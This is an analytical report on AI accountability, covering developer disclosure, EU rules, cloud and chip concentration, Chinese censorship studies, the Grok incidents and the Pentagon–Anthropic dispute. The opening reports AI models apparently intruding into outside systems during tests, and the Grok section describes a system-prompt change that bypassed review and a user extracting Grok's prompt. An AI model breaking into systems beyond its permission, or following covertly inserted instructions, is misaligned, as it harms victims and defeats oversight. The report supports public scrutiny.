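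The victim of such an intrusion may find signs of a break-in but probably can't tell from its records that the intruder was an AI model taking a test. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer to explain what happened, and often to disclose that it happened at all. Four large developers acknowledged incidents within a few months of each other, which may mean some looked for cases, or admitted to them, only after another company had. If so, earlier intrusions could have gone unreported.

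Disclosure can put pressure on a company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of OpenAI, describes an uproar over the company's safety protocols and notes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. It calls the timing a public-relations move. OpenAI had already agreed with California's attorney general to add such a director by late October, so the appointment is weak evidence that the uproar changed anything.

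Employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders about unreleased models and internal tests. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job.

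Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the rules. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can really need confidentiality and still apply its rules more harshly to people who embarrass it. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may also affect what outsiders learn. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who is unsure what counts as sensitive will probably tell an outside evaluator less.

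### Rules that require disclosure

AI companies have a mixed record on earlier promises, so a promise to be more open may not be enough. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping that promise, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite. Companies were then asked about it directly for the 2025 index, and 8 of the 13 it covered disclosed their security measures. The two groups of companies are not the same, but some of the 13 published the information because they were asked. Promises seem to work better when someone checks them and publishes the results.

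The European Union has gone further than voluntary promises. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Companies that had signed the code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11 points higher on the index than those that had not. This does not show that the code made them more open. It appeared halfway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues think it came too late to affect the results. Companies that were already fairly open may simply have been more willing to sign. The gap also depends heavily on IBM, and without it the signatories lead by only 4 points. (One of the index's leaders helped to write the code, which gives their caution about its effects some extra weight.)

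The Act requires developers to disclose fairly little to the public. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signed the code. Much of the other information they must disclose goes to regulators or to businesses that build on the model. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing more.

| Who receives it | What EU rules provide for |
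|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data |
| Businesses that build on a model | Information about its abilities and limits |
| The Commission's AI Office | Technical documents on request; reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models |

This division makes some sense, because a regulator can see trade secrets or details of an unrepaired flaw without passing them to rivals or attackers. But the public then has to trust the regulator to understand what it receives and act on it. These rules would give some help to the ministry choosing hospital software, since a training-data summary might show that the model was trained on the sister company's brochures, though it would be much less likely to show an instruction to favour that company.

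Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It had none of these powers in the spring, when it was asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. These powers may still be weak against a model that a company has not offered in Europe, because there are no sales there to block.

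The agents' break-ins are becoming the first serious test of the Act's rules. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the rules would be weakest for models that companies have not released, which outsiders also know least about.

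## Measurements: how concentrated AI supply is and how easily buyers can switch

A buyer who gets no answers from one AI developer can switch to another fairly easily, because several developers now sell models of similar quality. Leaving the cloud companies whose computers run the models is much harder, and a handful of firms own most of those computers.

### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates, from company accounts and analysts' figures, that specialised chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. All three companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC.

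Nvidia's position is weaker than its share suggests, because four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's summary of company disclosures up to January 2026. Some of these customers also compete with it. Google holds around a quarter of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that is on chips Google designed. Nvidia and its biggest customers therefore depend on each other, while a university that wants a few hundred chips has very little bargaining power.

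Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The exact share is uncertain because the data omits some owners and compares chips by their rated maximum speed.

The companies that develop leading models are more evenly matched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of them were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have been using more than OpenAI.

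But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's, so Google rents computers to one of its closest rivals. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it more costly for developers to switch cloud providers, and could give the providers sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

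### Who sells cloud computing

Companies worldwide spent 168 billion dollars on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon's AWS had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Over the year, AWS lost three percentage points and Google gained three, but the three companies' combined share fell only from 62% to 61%.

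SpaceX (3%) and Anthropic (2%) entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. Their arrival could be a sign of new competition, but Anthropic also buys from the older cloud companies it competes with, so some of what its customers pay goes to those companies.

The market looks more concentrated in Britain and the rest of Europe. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of sales of basic computing, storage and networking in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10%. These shares are not directly comparable with Synergy's because they cover a narrower set of services. AWS and Microsoft also appear to be the largest suppliers to the British public sector. According to Tech Policy Press, smaller cloud companies complained to the CMA that some public contracts were not fairly put out to tender and that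 the largest companies had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants.

Fewer organisations depend on AI than on the cloud. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. But many organisations will get AI through software they already have. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reports that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use the Microsoft products that the CMA is now examining. The easiest AI assistant for them to adopt is probably the one that Microsoft adds to those products.

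### How close the rival models are

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of models' abilities. In the index it published in May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's and Anthropic's best each scored about 156, and Meta's best scored 155. The uncertainty on each score is larger than these differences, so a buyer could not be confident that any of the four was ahead.

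The best open-weight models were further behind, by an average of 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model typically reached a given score four months after a closed one.

Open models are further behind on other tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, used 17 sets of test questions and found a much larger gap on those that developers could not see in advance, possibly because some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions like the public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports longer delays on particular skills, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar range for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

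| What the models were tested on | Published | Open-weight models' delay |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General abilities (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public test questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private test questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
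| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

How much a delay matters depends on the job. A ministry that was happy in the spring with its model for summarising documents could do the same work with an open-weight model by the autumn. But a bank that must find the flaws in its software before criminals do would be badly exposed if it were six months behind. These comparisons cover only models that a developer has released or allowed others to test, so they could understate the lead of a company that keeps its best model private.

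### What keeps customers where they are

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change provider in a year. Two other findings suggest that competition is weak, though low switching alone could just mean that customers are happy. Many customers told the CMA that moving was not worth it, and AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above what they needed to pay their investors. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about 500 million pounds a year.

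Stored data is one of the things that make it hard for customers to switch cloud providers. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out. These fees burden small customers most, along with those that store a lot relative to their spending. A hospital with decades of scans would pay far more to leave than a new company of the same size.

Differences in tools and skills also make it harder to switch clouds. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so engineers may have to rebuild their systems when they move. The CMA also found that staff often lack skills that transfer to another cloud. Microsoft has a further advantage because it owns Windows and other software that customers want to run in the cloud. AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers.

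Many customers get discounts by promising to spend a certain amount. The CMA concluded that rivals can profitably compete for these customers and that the agreements do not currently harm competition.

Changing an AI model involves much less of this. The model doesn't normally store the customer's records, and pointing a program at another developer's API can take minutes. Most of the work is rewriting prompts and checking that the new model does the job properly. A ministry that kept a few hundred old bids with known correct rankings could do much of that checking in a day or two. The work grows if the ministry has built agents that use dozens of tools, because their prompts and safety checks may all depend on how one model behaves.

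In the earlier agency example, the supplier could demand up to 50 in the first year. If the rival service were worth 97 instead of 80, and switching cost 5 instead of 30, the supplier could demand at most 8.

Even so, many companies stay with the same developer. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported that 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Andreessen Horowitz found that year that 37% of the businesses it surveyed used five or more models. Both surveys are fairly old, and both firms invest in AI companies. But if the 11% figure is roughly right, customers leave model developers at least ten times as often as British customers leave their cloud companies.

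Governments face another obstacle to switching, because a model often needs security clearance before officials can use it with sensitive material. They can't move that work to a better model until it has been cleared too, which became important when the Pentagon set out to replace Claude.

### Do the cloud owners gain whoever wins?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that it hardly matters to cloud companies which AI developer succeeds. Every developer needs computers to train and run its models, and most rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies can charge high prices if computing capacity stays scarce. If models become cheaper to run, people will use them more, and the cloud companies can sell more at a lower cost.

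The owners also take a share of developers' revenue. AI Now reported that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, though the companies changed their terms in April 2026. When customers buy Anthropic's models through another company's cloud, Anthropic pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

The opposing case is that even a large supplier cannot demand much if it has close rivals. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than 65 billion dollars in annualised revenue. They describe developers competing hard for customers. In July the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that a typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2,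 and the cheapest about 90% less. Customers would have a good reason to try one of these models if their current developer raised its prices sharply or made unwelcome demands.

AI Now was wrong to write in 2025 that AI had little market demand and no profitable uses in sight. Anthropic's revenue alone now makes that claim hard to defend. But AI Now's argument about cloud providers doesn't depend on weak demand, and it has mostly held up during the boom. Cloud spending has doubled in two years, and the three largest providers have kept almost the same combined share of the market.

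The two sides are partly talking about different layers, model developers and cloud companies. Competition between developers protects a buyer from any one developer, but it doesn't protect the buyer from the cloud company, and may even deepen the buyer's dependence on it. If a ministry uses AWS to switch between five developers' models, each developer has little leverage over it, but the ministry now reaches all five through one account, which AWS can price or suspend.

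However, a cloud company can earn a great deal from AI without having leverage over a particular customer, such as a ministry, especially when two similar companies also want its business. The CMA concluded in 2025 that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers and rarely determined which one a customer chose, though it expected AI to matter more over time.

### When different models make the same mistake

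Suppliers are less useful as a check on one another if their models make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models tended to make the same errors even across companies.

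Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a badly worded question can mislead any reader, but it still weakens the check. Suppose two models each choose the wrong bid in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. If the second model is wrong in half of the cases where the first is, both will be wrong in 5%. If the ministry reviews only the cases where the models disagree, it will then miss five times as many mistakes.

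Comparing models from different companies should still work fairly well against deliberate favouritism, because the models are unlikely to share a hidden instruction. They may share blind spots, though, because they learned from much the same text.

Shared errors can also harm people who never chose a supplier. If most employers screen job applications with the same two or three models, an applicant whom one model unfairly marks down may be turned away almost everywhere. If a hundred different recruiters had read the application, at least one would probably have disagreed with the low score.

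### Second suppliers, public computers and open weights

Regulators have started by making it cheaper to leave a cloud provider. In March 2026 the CMA accepted non-binding promises from AWS and Microsoft to cut egress fees and make their clouds work better with others (*Actions on cloud and business software*). Under the new terms, AWS gives departing customers credits to cover the cost of moving their data, according to The Stack. After six months, the CMA reported in *Business software and cloud services* (2026) that the companies could do more. The EU has gone further with a law that from January 2027 bans switching charges.

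The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft's business software "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules on matters such as bundling and compatibility. Such rules could affect whether offices can easily use another company's AI assistant in Word. Consultation on the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed.

Buyers can also protect themselves by keeping a second supplier. Large cloud customers are more likely than small ones to do this, but the CMA found that they still spend most of their money with one main provider. An unused second contract may not help much in a dispute, since staff won't know how to use the second supplier's system. A ministry would get more protection by sending, say, a tenth of its real work to the second supplier, preferably one that runs on a different cloud. It is hard to tell from the available figures whether buyers who do this get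 better terms, because the large customers who can afford two suppliers would have more bargaining power anyway.

Public computing capacity is still tiny compared with what AI companies have. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 300 times that capacity. A computer of this size cannot compete in training the most capable models, but it could run an open-weight model for many officials or let independent researchers examine one.

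Open weights offer the strongest protection against losing a service. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw it, raise its price or read the ministry's prompts. If the ministry has no suitable chips, it can pay any of several companies to run the model, and switch if one becomes difficult to work with. But it still depends on someone to publish the next version. Meta published the weights of Llama 4, but Epoch AI lists its successor, Muse Spark, as available through an API. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a government worried that a model has secret loyalties may not want to rely on them, although with the weights it could at least investigate.

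Wider access to capable models also carries risks. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. Releasing a model's weights can free a ministry from its supplier but also give attackers a useful tool, so open weights are a better remedy for dependence on everyday models than on the most dangerous ones.

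## Observed cases: states and companies that watched or steered people through AI

Governments have left the clearest record of using AI to watch and steer people, because they publish laws and purchasing contracts. Two of the best-known company cases involve the same chatbot, Grok, and came to light largely because its behaviour was easy to spot.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology works. They used a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Among nearly three million government contracts, they found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from one quarter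 to the next.

When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small example of rulers needing fewer people to keep order.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affects whether unrest breaks out in a prefecture when people are protesting elsewhere in China. Where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. Combining facial recognition with cameras reduced the effect by at least half, while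 cameras alone made no clear difference.

The estimate of a quarter is rough, since the data in the baseline analysis fit any reduction from almost none to about half. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests. But police who invest in AI may also do other things that these contracts don't show, such as recruiting more informers.

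The purchases helped the suppliers too. Two years after winning a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than expected (49% more), including some for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the state's ability to coerce people, not that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

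### What researchers have found since

That study's data ended before ChatGPT was released. A follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest. This pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in trade in other advanced technologies.

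These purchases also tended to coincide with a decline in democratic institutions. The technology may not have caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down may buy surveillance systems and weaken the courts at the same time. The deals also don't show whether the seller's government can see what the systems record. Such access would be an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

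In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction errors limit what such systems can do for a ruler. In a city of ten million people, 1,000 of whom would organise a protest, a system that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. A stricter setting that flags 60% of the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else would reduce the number wrongly flagged to about 10,000, but miss 400 organisers. Punishing too many innocent people can provoke a backlash, and citizens also adapt, for instance by wearing masks or moving to private chats.

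The argument is convincing against the idea of perfect control, but less so against the smaller effect that Beraja and colleagues measured. Wrongly flagging 100,000 people does a government little harm if the police only watch them. Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example, China's sudden retreat from its zero-Covid rules after protests in late 2022, also seems to have had more to do with unpopular lockdowns than with prediction errors.

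AI can also shift power within a state. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026) describes how Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy that does the work remains fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei regard AI as a workaround that lets the central leadership see more without restructuring the agencies, and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities.

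Governments are still expanding these systems. On 16 November 2026, police in Hong Kong switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network. The police say they will keep personal data for at most six months and that officers will review whatever the system flags, according to *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper.

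### Censorship in Chinese language models

The Chinese government openly requires AI companies to restrict what their models tell people. Since August 2023, its rules have required providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, and regulators check how models answer political questions.

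Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused at most 3% of the time. The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, up to 22% for DeepSeek compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

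The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM refused least of the four and was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution, however, that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

A newer study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tests more directly what the models' refusals are meant to prevent. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. They then changed only the names of the cities and the government.

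| Model | Refused when the request was about China | Refused when it was about a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 90% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 71% | 13% |

A generally cautious model would refuse both versions about equally often. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors were similarly more concerned about collective action than about criticism. But the models are less selective, because they also refuse some requests that only involve criticising the government.

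*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) asked current models hundreds of political questions and found that recent Chinese models, apart from DeepSeek's latest, rarely refused to answer and often endorsed official positions instead. Qwen3.8 Max appears in both studies, so the difference in refusals probably comes largely from what the models were asked to do. It seems that a model may answer a question about a protest but refuse to help organise one.

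The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), only 17 to 41% of their answers were balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. *R1dacted* (2025) found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts used to study censorship in DeepSeek's R1, but this low refusal rate alone doesn't show that its answers were balanced. Users can see that a refusal leaves something out, but they may not notice when a fluent official answer does the same.

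Ozerov found that Chinese models were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, and generally less favourable when told they were working for a company in the United States. Some also criticised the Chinese government freely, and one answered plainly that China violates human rights.

This matters to foreign buyers who download a Chinese model to avoid depending on a supplier. The download includes any restrictions trained into the weights, but not those the company adds to its own online service. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of restriction, though they found the gap between Chinese and foreign requests even among open-weight models. Ozerov reports that further training by other developers has reduced the bias in some versions of Qwen, but that it can still appear.

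### Bias that nobody ordered

A model can favour a government without anyone having instructed it to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web text used to train models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of them.

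To test whether such text affects a model, they further trained Llama 2, a small American model, on 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Large commercial models fit this pattern. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

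Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese state wanted to shape what newspaper readers believed, and American developers collected the resulting text along with their other training data. China's government benefits from the models' bias, although it doesn't control the models, since it can't instruct or withdraw them. Governments that learn of this effect now have a reason to fill the web with text meant for models.

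Researchers can also mistake a model's lack of information for censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its method sometimes counted a response as a refusal when it only indicated that the model had no information about a politician. The evidence of deliberate steering is therefore strongest where a test result matches a written instruction, such as a law or a line in a system prompt.

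### Grok in May and July 2025

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). X users noticed at once because Grok's replies were public, and the behaviour lasted only a few hours.

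The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies. The company said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and that it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add further checks and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say who had made the change or what had happened to them. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

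Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots often make up explanations for their own behaviour, but xAI confirmed that the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Musk had previously accused South African politicians of pushing for the genocide of white people, which made many people suspicious but is not evidence that he ordered the change. Even if xAI's account is true, it means that one employee could briefly decide what a widely used chatbot told the public.

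The July incident was different because nobody has identified an instruction behind it. Two days after xAI released Grok 4, the programmer Simon Willison checked reports from X users that it was looking up Musk's opinions. He asked for a one-word answer on whether Grok supported Israel or Palestine. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel" (Willison, 2025, *Grok*).

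Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, which it readily repeated, and found no mention of Musk. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify Musk as its maker's owner. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran broader searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Another user saw it search its own earlier posts instead and answer "Palestine".

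Four days after Willison's post, xAI gave much the same explanation and added the instruction to disregard Musk's stated beliefs. Outsiders still cannot verify xAI's claim that the behavior was unintended.

### What the known cases leave out

Both Grok incidents were unusually easy to discover. In May, the chatbot publicly raised a strange subject in unrelated conversations. In July, it displayed its searches, and anyone could repeat the test. Outsiders would have neither kind of clue if an AI supplier slightly favoured one bidder in a ministry's private rankings.

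The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common subtle steering is. If outsiders had only a 5% chance of catching each subtle attempt, there would be about a 36% chance that they missed all of 20 separate attempts by companies. So the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that companies haven't tried subtle steering. It also isn't evidence that steering works, and the hidden instruction in the eight-week experiment barely changed users' opinions.

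Chinese censorship is a partial exception because researchers know what to look for. The government has published its rules, and Pan and Xu could choose topics it was already known to have censored. Nobody has a comparable list of topics for a company whose aims are secret. Even with a list, refusals are harder to study than deleted posts. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal.

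The surveillance figures could also be distorted if American firms are reluctant to announce sales to autocracies, which would make China look worse by comparison. But Beraja and colleagues got very similar results when they left the United States out of their comparisons. They also found both American and Chinese firms openly announcing deals with governments such as Kuwait's and Saudi Arabia's.

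Outsiders can also use AI to watch the powerful. Beraja and colleagues trained a neural network to sort firms' software by intended customer. They also used a language-processing program to help find surveillance deals in more than 15,000 documents, and people checked the results. Liu and colleagues used AI to classify models' replies and checked a sample against human judgements. These were academics with research budgets, but Willison needed only a cheap subscription and a chatbot that would reveal its own instructions. All of them relied on information that a controller had left in the open and could later withhold. A police force, for example, can stop publishing its contracts.

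## Case: the Pentagon, Anthropic and other disputes over withdrawn AI services

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. A lawsuit can force a government and a company to reveal information both would rather keep private. The court records in this case show how much the military relied on one AI supplier and what the government could do to that supplier in return.

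### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified networks, Axios reported at the time.

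Anthropic let the Pentagon do things that ordinary customers could not, such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

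The public argument was less polite than the two men's emails. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on both uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts. There was also friction after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

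On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

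Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both allowed a six-month phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon.

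Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close".

### How long it took to leave

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The agencies may have lost something by dropping it, though. On 2 March the health department was still asking its staff to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

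The military set a longer deadline. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. The work itself may have taken a very different amount of time, since officials could have allowed six months out of caution, and California's preliminary injunction in late March suspended some of the measures.

Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six more months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that this contradicted the ban on contractors using it. The phase-out is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic advance notice. It was not absurd, though, since a gradual exit can be safer than an abrupt one.

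The exit also coincided with the war with Iran. Fox News reported in April that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, though this doesn't establish that Claude was one of them. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model the same month, according to news reports in the California court record.

### Why Anthropic won in California

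Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Her evidence included the orders themselves, in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance". The timing also counted against the government, because Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years while officials cleared and praised its models. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about sabotage until the dispute became public.

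The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this argument, partly because the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that were true, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

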